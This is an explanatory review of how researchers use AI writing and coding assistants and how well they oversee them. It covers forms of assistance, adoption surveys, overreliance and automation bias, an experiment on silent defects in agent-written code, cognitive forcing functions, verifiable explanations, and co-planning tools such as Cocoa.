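# Writing papers and code with AI assistants: interaction designs that keep people in control

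## How people write papers and code with AI assistants

An AI writing or programming assistant is a program that produces text or code while a person works, sometimes on request and sometimes unasked. It uses a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have used such assistants to polish their English, draft paragraphs, search for literature and write data analysis scripts. Many programmers now hand over whole tasks. The person still decides what the work is for and puts their name on it, but how much else they do depends a lot on the form of assistance.

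### Four forms of assistance

The *Survey Questions* from DORA, a Google research program on software teams, distinguish four modes of working with AI: predictive text, chat, collaborative changes across a codebase, and an agent that works in the background. People who write prose can use AI in the same four ways.

A researcher might want to shorten a methods paragraph about which patients a blood-pressure study left out. She might also need a function, a short reusable piece of code, to clean the readings. It should remove duplicate records and treat 999 as missing, because the clinic entered that value when nobody took a reading.

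With inline completion, the assistant shows a possible continuation in grey at the cursor as she types. She presses one key to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. This works quite well for the function, where she writes its name and a line saying what it should do, and the assistant suggests the body a few lines at a time. She wants to shorten the paragraph, though, and completion is bad at this because it adds text. She has to retype each sentence and see whether the assistant suggests a shorter ending. She can intervene at every suggestion, and she never has to state her goal.

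A researcher using chat has to say what she wants. She pastes in a paragraph, asks for a version half as long, and gets a new paragraph back. She can intervene when she words the request, when she follows up, and when she copies the reply into her manuscript. But chat often doesn't show her what changed, so she has to compare the versions herself. Suppose her paragraph said that the study excluded patients with fewer than two readings, and the new one says that it excluded patients with missing readings. The new sentence is shorter and reads better, but it describes a different study. If she asks for a function, it also comes back as a block to copy, written by a model that was given only the data she pasted in.

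In a shared document or editor, the assistant works directly on the text and shows its proposals as a diff, a display of changes that the user can accept or reject one by one. The altered exclusion rule stands out because the old words are struck through beside the new ones, and she can reject that change and keep the rest. For the code, the diff may cover several files, since the script that calls the function has to change too. The diff doesn't show changes that the assistant should have made but didn't.

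A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and iterates on a programming task with little step-by-step direction. The researcher gives it a whole task rather than a piece of text, such as writing the cleaning function, running it on the raw file and fixing whatever fails, or shortening the methods section and making it agree with the analysis code. She can set the goal and limits beforehand, stop the run or answer permission requests while the agent works, and review the result afterwards. The permission requests matter because, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the finished code. For example, the agent could write a correct cleaning function but overwrite the raw readings in the process.

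### Prism, a tool that combined several forms

Commercial products mix these forms. OpenAI launched Prism on 27 January 2026 as a free online workspace for papers in LaTeX, the typesetting language common in mathematics and physics. Prism is based on Crixet, a LaTeX platform OpenAI had bought. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026), the model GPT-5.2 worked inside the project, with access to the paper's structure, equations and references, and could change the document in place when an author asked. Co-authors could edit at the same time.

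A librarian at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried it a month later and described it in a walk-through, HKUST Library's *Prism*. A chat box sits under the manuscript, and the author chooses Keep or Undo for each proposed correction. A newer Agent feature could search the literature, check existing citations and update the project files, with the author's approval before each change. When the librarian asked it for papers to cite in a manuscript, it found five relevant ones, all with correct links. It then added two sentences to the related-work section to cover all five, which the librarian thought was thin. An author who checked only the bibliography entries would have found nothing wrong, because they were accurate.

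OpenAI is closing Prism, its environment for writing scientific papers, on 1 January 2027 after eleven months and will then delete its data, according to 窓の杜's *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026), a Japanese report that warns users to export any remaining projects. OpenAI offers these users a guide for moving to Codex, its coding agent. It now offers academics access to its general product, promising free ChatGPT to up to 200,000 researchers in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* (16 November 2026).

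### How many people work this way

The most quoted figures on programmers come from surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Its 2025 survey drew over 49,000 responses, and 31% of those who answered the question on AI agents used them at work, according to *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share had reached 59% by late April 2026, in a much smaller Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 people. Most of the increase came from daily use, which rose from 14% to 37%. Use was somewhat lower among academic researchers, of whom 28% used agents daily, 9% weekly and 12% less often.

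These respondents are volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own site, blog and mailing list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Somewhat oddly, the share who used no AI also rose from 14% to 21% over the same months, which suggests that the two samples differ in more than when they were collected.

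A survey by JetBrains, which sells AI coding tools, found much higher use. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% daily. The figures come from more than 15,000 responses, which the company reweighted to match the world's developers. The gap between the surveys is probably due more to a few months of growth and a different way of finding respondents than to the students and executives in Stack Overflow's sample, since the figure for its full-stack developers alone is also 59%. Both sources show use rising. JetBrains found that use of one agent, Claude Code, rose from 18% in January to about 39% by the summer.

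Stack Overflow's full 2026 survey, published in October, doesn't settle the matter, because it asked a different question. Of 17,464 respondents, 65.9% used programming assistants or agents, according to Libnanews' *Developers*, and that puts inline completion and agents in one box. Nobody should read it as the next point after 31% and 59%. The share of work that people delegate may be more telling anyway. JetBrains asked developers how much of the previous month's code came entirely from agents, and the average was about 47%, as @IT's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* relates. Developers wrote another 38% themselves with AI help and 27% without. (The answers came in bands and the averages use the midpoints, which is how they add up to more than 100.)

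Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated chatbot use in papers without relying on what people admit to. They examined 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They started from 379 ordinary words, such as *these*, *potential* and *delves*, whose use had jumped since chatbots arrived, and extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to estimate how often it would have appeared without chatbots. The trend predicted that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would contain *these*, but 50% did.

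The step from there to a share of assisted papers takes a little algebra. Let β be the share of abstracts that a model helped to write, p the share that would contain the word without help, and q the share that do contain it. Among unassisted abstracts a fraction p have the word; among assisted ones, at most all of them do. So q is at most (1 − β)p + β, and rearranging gives

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

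For *these*, the bound is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. The bound is low because many assisted abstracts don't use the word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore looked for papers that contained at least one word from a set large enough that nearly every assisted paper should have one, which brings the bound close to the true share. In simulations where they knew the true share, the method's estimate was off by less than two percentage points.

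The share of full papers showing signs of AI help was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. Nature's news report of 20 August, *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026), takes its headline from the December figure. In 255-word samples from December 2025 papers, 68% of Discussion passages showed signs of AI help but only 32% of Methods passages did, so the researcher with her methods paragraph is a less common case. In 2025, the share was 37% for papers from countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for papers from the rest of the world, which is consistent with authors using these tools to overcome a language barrier.

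The 89% estimate counts any paper in which a model left traces of its vocabulary, so polishing a few sentences may be enough. NTU Singapore's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) uses a narrower measure: a detection program classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers examined. The 89% estimate also assumes that people's own vocabulary would have kept to its old trend. People may by now have picked up the chatbots' favorite words or learned to avoid them, and Holzwarth and colleagues concede that they can't tell which effect is stronger. They think both effects are small compared with that of direct AI editing, and they cite a publisher's mid-2025 survey in which over 70% of respondents used a language model for writing.

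### The loop, and the words for it

Whichever form of assistance a researcher picks, she repeats the same steps. She sets the goal, divides the work between herself and the assistant, receives help, checks it, and accepts it or sends it back. She remains responsible for the result. With inline completion, she repeats these steps every few seconds and hardly notices them, but with an agent she may do so only once an hour and then have several hundred lines to check.

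Control is the user's ability to set the goal, redirect the work, and accept or refuse the result. Oversight is what a person does to follow and evaluate an assistant's work, and it is effective only if the person catches and corrects the errors that matter. Verification is finding out whether an output is correct and does what the user wanted, and verification cost is the time and effort this takes. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or redoing output that is right.

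Suppose the cleaning function identifies duplicates by patient number alone, when it should have used patient number and visit date. It deletes everyone's second visit, but it runs without errors and the table looks tidy. This is a silent defect, an error in output that looks finished and passes the checks the user can see. If she keeps the function, that is overreliance. If the function had been correct and she had spent an afternoon writing her own instead, that would have been underreliance.

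The example also shows the difference between feeling in control, exercising control, and catching errors, which people often confuse. The librarian who tested Prism wrote that its confirmation prompts mean "you stay in control", which is true in the sense that authors can refuse a change. But an author can press Keep on forty changes, feel in control, and still miss that one of them contains the wrong exclusion rule. In the same walk-through, the librarian tells authors to verify what they accept, because they remain responsible for it.

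### Writing as planning, translating and reviewing

Many designs for writing assistants build on *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing*, which Linda Flower and John R. Hayes of Carnegie Mellon University published in 1981. They asked people to think aloud while writing and studied the transcripts. The transcripts showed writers moving back and forth between preparing, writing and rewriting, which were usually taught at the time as stages to follow in order.

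Flower and Hayes instead described three processes. Planning means coming up with ideas, organizing them and setting goals. Translating means putting the ideas into sentences. Reviewing means evaluating and revising the text or the plan. Writers switch between these processes using what Flower and Hayes called a monitor, a sense of when to switch, and any process can interrupt another. For example, a writer halfway through a sentence may see that it is false and go back to the plan. The model also includes the writer's long-term memory and the task environment, which consists of the assignment, the audience and the text written so far. Writers also change their goals as they learn from what they have just written.

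That last point is why the model matters for assistants. If people find out what they think partly by writing sentences, a writer who lets a tool supply the sentences loses occasions for planning. Holzwarth and colleagues raise the same worry about authors who only proofread what a language model has drafted. Flower and Hayes's model has limits here because they studied people writing alone, and Hayes added collaborators and the writing medium only in a later version. It still carries over fairly well to programming. The researcher plans what the function should do, translates that into code and reviews it, with the advantage that she can run the code and see what happens.

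### What sets science apart

Running the code is a weaker check for a researcher than for someone building a web shop. The shop's programmer knows what an invoice total should be and can test for it, but the researcher is cleaning her data to learn something nobody knows yet. If blood pressure appears to fall between the first visit and the second, the drug may work or the function may have dropped the wrong rows, and the number looks the same either way. Similarly, a fluent summary of five papers may or may not be faithful to them, and only someone who has read all five can tell.

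The other difference is that named people answer for every claim. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy and integrity. The people named as authors are therefore responsible for everything the assistant contributed, whether or not they looked at it. Readers mostly can't tell which parts came from the assistant. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of the journals had clear rules on the matter.

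## Why people accept output they have not checked

People who have to answer for an assistant's work have good reason to check it, yet in many experiments people accept wrong output that they could have caught. Estimating how often this happens requires care, because the easiest number to collect is nearly useless.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions while the researcher with the blood-pressure data works on her scripts, and 80 of them are right. She accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones.

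| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong suggestions | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Her overreliance is the share of wrong suggestions she accepted, 14/20 or 70%. Her underreliance is the share of right suggestions she rejected, 4/80 or 5%. She will probably care most about the share of her accepted suggestions that are wrong, because those end up in her paper. That share is 14/90, or about 16%, and it depends on the assistant as well as on her. If a better model got 95 out of 100 suggestions right and she accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, this share would fall to about 4%, even though she was no better at spotting errors.

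The acceptance rate is much easier to collect, because software can log it without anyone knowing which suggestions were right. Hers is 90%. Someone who accepted all 80 right suggestions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones would have the same rate, with an overreliance of 50%. So would someone who accepted 70 right ones and all 20 wrong ones, with an overreliance of 100%. A person who accepted nine in ten suggestions at random, without reading any, would also have a rate of 90%.

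People can also reject a wrong suggestion and still get the answer wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, therefore distinguish three responses to a wrong suggestion: following it, replacing it with a different wrong answer, and finding the right one. If the researcher rewrites all ten rejected suggestions correctly, she ends up with 86 right out of 100. Accepting everything would have given her 80, so checking gains her at most six more correct answers.

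### What a check is worth

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people weigh effort against benefits, mostly without noticing, when they decide whether to rely on an AI. They can do the task themselves, verify the AI's suggestion, or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes no effort, but the suggestion will sometimes be wrong. If verifying an answer takes about as much work as finding it, many people will accept the suggestion unchecked.

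One way to write this down is that a check pays when

p × d × L > V,

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would find the error, L is the cost of missing it, and V is the verification cost. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that her cleaning function has a silent defect. Reading through the code would reveal it 60% of the time, and missing it would cost her 200 minutes of rerunning analyses and redrawing figures. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 minutes. She should read the code if that takes five minutes and skip it if it takes ten.

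The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the defect would survive into a published paper and take her a 40-hour week to fix, the same reading is worth 72 minutes. Trying the function on a patient with two visits instead takes a minute and would almost certainly reveal that it drops the second visit, so d might rise to 0.95 for that defect. Rerunning an example that the function already handles has a d close to zero for the same defect, so it isn't worth even the few seconds it takes.

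Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the general idea in five experiments with 731 people from an online panel. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people working alone achieved in pilot runs. Using four exits made it easier to tell reliance from chance, because someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong suggestion only a quarter of the time, compared with half for a yes-or-no question. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

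In a 10-by-10 maze, the line showing the route made no difference to overreliance, presumably because people could solve the maze at a glance. It also made no clear difference at 25 by 25, which the researchers hadn't expected. At 50 by 50, where solving the maze unaided took real effort, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggested exit. When the researchers gave the same route in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong exits than with the line, and about as many as with no route at all.

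Two other results bear more directly on the cost-benefit idea. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents lowered overreliance. Participants could also choose between full pay with only the AI's suggestion and lower pay with the route as well. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for the route on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a route drawn as a line than for written directions. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

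The bonus result is hard to reconcile with the view that people can't help deferring to machines. But a maze is much easier to check than a manuscript. Every maze had one correct exit, and the highlighted route always revealed when an answer was wrong, which explanations from real models often fail to do. Only a few cents were at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave open whether their results apply to writing and other generative tasks.

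### Automation bias

Psychologists worried about people supervising machines long before language models existed. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for or weighing other evidence. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating the routine part of a job leaves a person to supervise and to step in when the machine fails, but removes the work that gave them the practice to do so. Later researchers added that reliable automation makes people complacent, since a machine that rarely fails gives them little reason to watch it.

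Automation bias, which sounds like a habit, is fairly easy to reconcile with the cost-benefit account, which describes a choice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form a general rule about whether to follow the AI instead of weighing each suggestion separately. This saves effort, and after fifty good suggestions a rule to follow the AI looks well founded. The difference between habit and choice matters more for remedies. If people choose not to check, making checking easier or mistakes more consequential should help, whereas a habit may need interrupting.

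### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied what happens when a coding agent's work looks finished but isn't. The 36 participants, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers, each did six short coding tasks a gym might need, such as billing members or recording class attendance. They had to use the agent, which edited the file directly. They could then read and change the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent questions. Their code had to pass a set of automatic tests before they could submit it, and they were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

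Each participant received two tasks of each of three types. In the first type, the agent wrote correct code. In the second, its code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic tests but broke one of the stated requirements. In the third, the code visibly failed the tests, and a comment explained what was wrong. The researchers varied the order of the tasks, and after the first three they showed participants how their solutions had done.

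Participants readily noticed the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). This count excludes one final task on which a participant did nothing. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, a difference too small to be a useful warning.

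Time distinguished the two outcomes much better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing a defect takes time, so this gap doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others find it. But participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, which is consistent with stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart rate, recorded with smart glasses and a watch, did not reliably show who was checking properly.

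Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, measured by their own ratings.
- Behavioral oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running extra tests.
- Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and fix it.

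This is much the same distinction as the one between feeling in control, acting to control, and catching errors, which the experiment shows can differ widely. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were still somewhat informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher on the task where they fixed the defect. So people seem to have some idea of when they are checking more carefully than usual, even though their confidence in the result hardly reflects it.

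More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. These results are worrying given Bainbridge's argument, because people learn to program mostly by writing programs, and they now hand that work to the agent.

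### Where the checking broke down

The participants who missed a defect had mostly checked the wrong things. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the logs and messages for all 71 tasks and found that in 65 of them the participant did at least one thing to check the code beyond running the compulsory tests.

In the billing task, the agent's code failed to subtract refunds from a member's total. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund reveals the defect, because the total should be zero and isn't. Running the example that came with the task doesn't reveal it. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible but doesn't reveal it either, since the code handled cancellations correctly. To succeed by testing, a participant had to suspect that refunds might go wrong, build an example with one, notice that the total was wrong, and then repair the code.

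Participants dropped out at every one of these steps. The 43 silent defects that remained in the code break down as follows.

| How far the participant got | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognize it | 5 |
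| Recognized the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Generic checking was by far the most common failure. It takes time and feels like diligence, but it had almost no chance of catching these defects (d in the inequality was close to zero). Several participants left the thinking to the agent by asking it to handle edge cases (unusual inputs that a program may get wrong) or to write the tests itself. An agent can write good tests, but someone who hasn't worked out what they cover can't know what they leave out. Even a good test needs someone who knows what the answer should be, because people can miss evidence that is on their screens, as five did here.

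How often people caught a defect also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 noticed that the code merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. Average confidence on those two tasks was 4.50 and 4.08. In the attendance task, the code removed duplicates by member alone, so anyone who attended two classes was dropped from the second. Three of 12 people fixed this mistake, which is almost the same as the one in the cleaning function that deletes every patient's second visit. Because the rates varied so much, the overall figure of 39% applies only to these six defects, and another six might have given 20% or 60%.

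In the experiment, a visible failure also seemed to make people more alert for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, as only six people had a correct task in between, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Fading alertness can't be the whole explanation for the drop to 9% after one good result. Within each round, participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and about 40% of those that came after it. If a failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, they should have gone back to about 39% rather than fallen to 9%. The difference may still be real, since it survived an adjustment for how hard each task was.

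The comparison between rounds is based on more data. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had fared. The share who did some extra checking stayed at about 91%, but their checks were better aimed, and they were more likely to recognize a defect when the evidence was in front of them. Practice may account for some of the gain, but a gain would also be expected if people had learned that p was higher than they thought.

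### Forcing people to think first

If people accept suggestions out of habit, designers can interrupt the habit with cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people reason about a problem as they decide. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs with 199 people online. Participants saw a picture of a meal, named the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and picked a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. One design hid the suggestion until people asked for it, another made them answer first and then let them change their answer, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The researchers compared these with ordinary designs that showed the suggestion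 and explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. The results below are for naming the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong. People working without the AI got 49% of those meals right, and forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by having it. Accuracy over all meals did not improve. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this to mean that forcing also made people reject some correct suggestions, so it reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It may well be for an exclusion rule in a clinical paper, because a researcher who needlessly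 redoes a correct sentence loses only some time.

The better people did with a design when the AI was wrong, the less they tended to like and trust it, which could make such tools hard to sell. Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. On the complete decision, ingredient and replacement together, people high in this trait went from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong, while the others went from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by about the same amount at naming the ingredient alone.

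*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to writing. Its 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted work, including an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay and meeting minutes. Each piece came with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to say what the AI must have assumed in choosing one of its steps. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

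The question about assumptions produced the lowest rate of overreliance, but its rate was significantly lower only than that of the "what if" question, which produced the highest. Neither question differed significantly from clicking the button. According to the paper's abstract, the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but these results leave open whether it helps or whether the "what if" question does some harm, perhaps by leading people to think about a step that was fine.

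The paper's adjusted analysis conflicts with its raw figures, which makes the results even harder to interpret. In the adjusted analysis, people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the control group's odds of a correct verdict (an odds ratio of 0.45), but in the raw figures they did best. The adjusted analysis also shows participants doing better on the drafts with errors, the reverse of the raw figures. The most likely explanation for several reversed results is that wrong verdicts were coded as right ones, but this isn't stated in the paper. Until the conflict is resolved, the study is weak evidence that questions about a plan reduce overreliance. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, though the people who answered it had the highest overreliance, which agrees with Buçinca and colleagues' findings.

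### Explanations

Having the AI explain its output is another popular remedy, meant to help people see when its reasoning has gone wrong, but it often doesn't reduce overreliance. Sometimes explanations increase it, because people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers one reason people accept output they have not checked. An explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person verify the answer, and most explanations instead describe how the AI reached it. A program that labels a hotel review as fake may highlight the words that weighed most in its decision, but seeing those words doesn't tell anyone whether the review is fake. A path highlighted through a maze does help, because a person can follow it to see whether it reaches the exit. Fok and Weld compare the maze to a class of problems in computer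 science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

A review of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies compared how well people and AI did together with how well each did alone. In five tasks, the AI's explanation let people verify its answer, and the combination did better than either alone in all five. In the other 24, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer, and the combination did better in only three. Even in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

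The pattern is striking, but it comes from only five studies, one of which is the maze study. Fok and Weld also decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The argument is still persuasive because it agrees with the cost-benefit account, in which an explanation is useful to the extent that it lowers V or raises d. It also explains why the written directions helped no more than having no route, even though they described the same route as the line. Fok and Weld add that verifiability comes in degrees and that for many tasks no explanation can provide it.

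The same test applies to what writing and coding assistants report about their work. If an agent reports that its function handles repeat visits, the researcher still has to find out whether that's true. If it shows her an example in which two input rows for one patient produce two output rows, she can see for herself. Similarly, the sentence in the original paper that a summary is based on is more useful to her than a paragraph defending the summary.

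### Is it reasonable to skip the check?

All these experiments count an accepted error as a failure, but a sensible person accepts some errors. She should skip a check that takes ten minutes and is expected to save only six, even though she'll sometimes be wrong. Fok and Weld therefore propose separate terms. Roughly, outcome-graded reliance concerns whether the advice someone took was right, and strategy-graded reliance concerns whether taking it was a good policy given what the person could know.

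People say they weigh whether checking is worth the effort. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the tool had been doing well. One admitted being aware of the habit as it happened and blamed a lack of discipline. A participant in the experiment said the tasks had felt low-stakes and so hadn't seemed to deserve more effort. The researchers accept this reasoning and say that reviewing everything exhaustively would defeat the purpose of delegating.

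The objection holds in some cases, and the effect of the 50-cent bonus in the maze study supports it, but it doesn't explain most of the missed defects. Only six of the 43 came from people who ran the compulsory tests and stopped there. In the other 37 cases, people checked further, but the defect stayed in the code. Someone who skips a check on purpose should also know that she is taking a chance, and would presumably say that she is only fairly sure of the result. But these participants mostly said they were sure.

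The person doing the calculation also has to estimate p, and her experience misleads her. One interviewee described looking closely at first and then deciding, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." That inference would be fair if she could see all the errors, but she remembers a silent defect she missed as a success.

The researcher with the 100 suggestions is in this position. She rejected ten of them, so as far as she can tell the assistant is wrong at most one time in ten, when the true rate is one in five. If a missed error loses her 200 minutes and a check finds 60% of errors, she'll think that checking the next suggestion is worth 12 minutes when it is worth 24. More experience of the same kind won't correct her estimate, because she'll keep counting the errors she misses as successes. She could get a better estimate by thoroughly checking a random sample of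 the suggestions she accepted, including those that look fine. One or two in every ten should turn out to be wrong.

The loss from missing an error, L, is hard to estimate for a different reason. Much of it may fall on other people. The researcher might lose 200 minutes if she discovers the missing visits herself. If she doesn't, people who build on her paper lose time, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that a drug works. She could be right that a ten-minute check isn't worth it to her, even though her readers would want her to do it.

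## Dividing the work: plans, steps and levels of control

A researcher who sees only finished work finds out late what the assistant decided along the way. Suppose she asks how other studies have treated patients with missing blood-pressure readings. The assistant chooses the search terms, picks the papers and decides what counts as missing, then gives her a two-page summary. If it searched only hospital trials, she may never notice, or she may notice only after reading the summary and have to start again.

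Yang and Weng (2025) called this way of working "fire-and-forget" in *ResearStudio*. They were describing deep-research agents, which search the web and write a report with citations, and they built one that a user can pause at any moment, correct and resume. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) also aims to let people redirect the research without restarting it. But according to *IDRBench* (2026), developers design and test most such systems to run on their own. Yang and Weng also tested their agent with nobody intervening, and it beat OpenAI's deep-research agent on GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. So a pause button needn't make an agent worse, but this test doesn't show whether people press it at the right moment.

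Most designs that give users more control rely on co-planning, in which the user and the assistant together edit the list of steps the assistant will follow.

### A plan inside the document

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) give the most fully worked-out example for researchers in *Cocoa*. They first spent an hour with each of nine PhD students, going through a project document the student had brought. These documents held meeting notes, to-do lists and open questions, and most of the larger tasks in them involved finding and reading papers. The students wanted help with this, but they wanted to keep the higher-level reasoning and synthesis for themselves, partly because ideas came to them while they tinkered. One worried about "feeling enough ownership" if the AI made the bigger decisions.

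Cocoa therefore leaves the division of labor open. The researcher with the blood-pressure data might type her question about missing readings into her project document, highlight it and call the agent. The agent uses the rest of the document as context and offers several plans. She picks one and, after some editing, has five steps:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| 1. List topics to search for | Agent |
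| 2. Choose a few papers to start from | Researcher |
| 3. Find related papers | Agent |
| 4. Summarize how each paper treats missing readings | Agent |
| 5. Decide which rule suits her data | Researcher |

In Cocoa, users can edit the plan like any bulleted list by rewriting, deleting or adding steps. A switch beside each step assigns it to the user or the agent. If a user changes step 2 from choosing papers to choosing authors, step 3 no longer makes sense, so Cocoa replaces the later steps with ones that fit.

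The steps then run like the cells of a computational notebook, where scientists run their analysis code one block at a time and see the result under each block. She can run the steps one by one or let the agent continue until it reaches a step assigned to her. At step 2 it stops and a sidebar opens, where she searches a database of papers and adds three she knows. Step 3 returns a dozen more. She removes two about home monitors and adds one that a colleague recommended, and the agent uses the corrected list in step 4. If the summaries show that half the papers are about children, she can reword step 3 and rerun it, and the agent redoes step 4 with the new papers. She can't run steps out of order, because each may depend on the one before.

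Errors build up along such a chain. If each of the three agent steps is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9³). Correcting the list after step 3 keeps its mistakes out of step 4 and is cheaper than finding them at the end. One participant in the later lab study ran steps one at a time to avoid paying for reruns.

### What the Cocoa studies measured

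In the lab study, 16 PhD students and postdocs in computer science or related fields each worked on two open questions from their own projects. They used Cocoa for one question and an ordinary chat window for the other. Both systems ran the same agent, built on GPT-4o, with the same access to papers. Participants rated each system on five-point scales, and Feng and colleagues used the recordings to time what participants did.

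| | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer (median) | 3 | 4 |
| Easy to use (median) | 4.5 | 4 |
| General usefulness (median) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Time spent planning or prompting | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Time spent correcting output or doing own steps | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| Time spent reading output | 54.1% | 33.6% |

The steering result is solid for such a small study, since nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat (p = 0.005). The claim that Cocoa improved steering "without sacrificing ease-of-use" is weaker. The test found no significant difference in ease of use, but a sample of 16 is too small to rule out a modest one, and Cocoa's median rating was half a point lower.

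Feng and colleagues interpret the drop in reading time as a move from passive consumption to active engagement, which fits the rise in corrections. But in the silent-defect experiment, successful checking was associated with more time spent not typing. Participants using Cocoa may have checked better or checked less, and we can't tell which because Feng and colleagues didn't grade the papers and summaries for correctness.

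The usage figures have the same weakness as acceptance rates. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps, reassigned 15, and deleted about 2 of the roughly 13 items an average step returned. Feng and colleagues take the low deletion rate as a sign that the agent was reasonably precise, but the rate would also be low if people had let irrelevant papers through.

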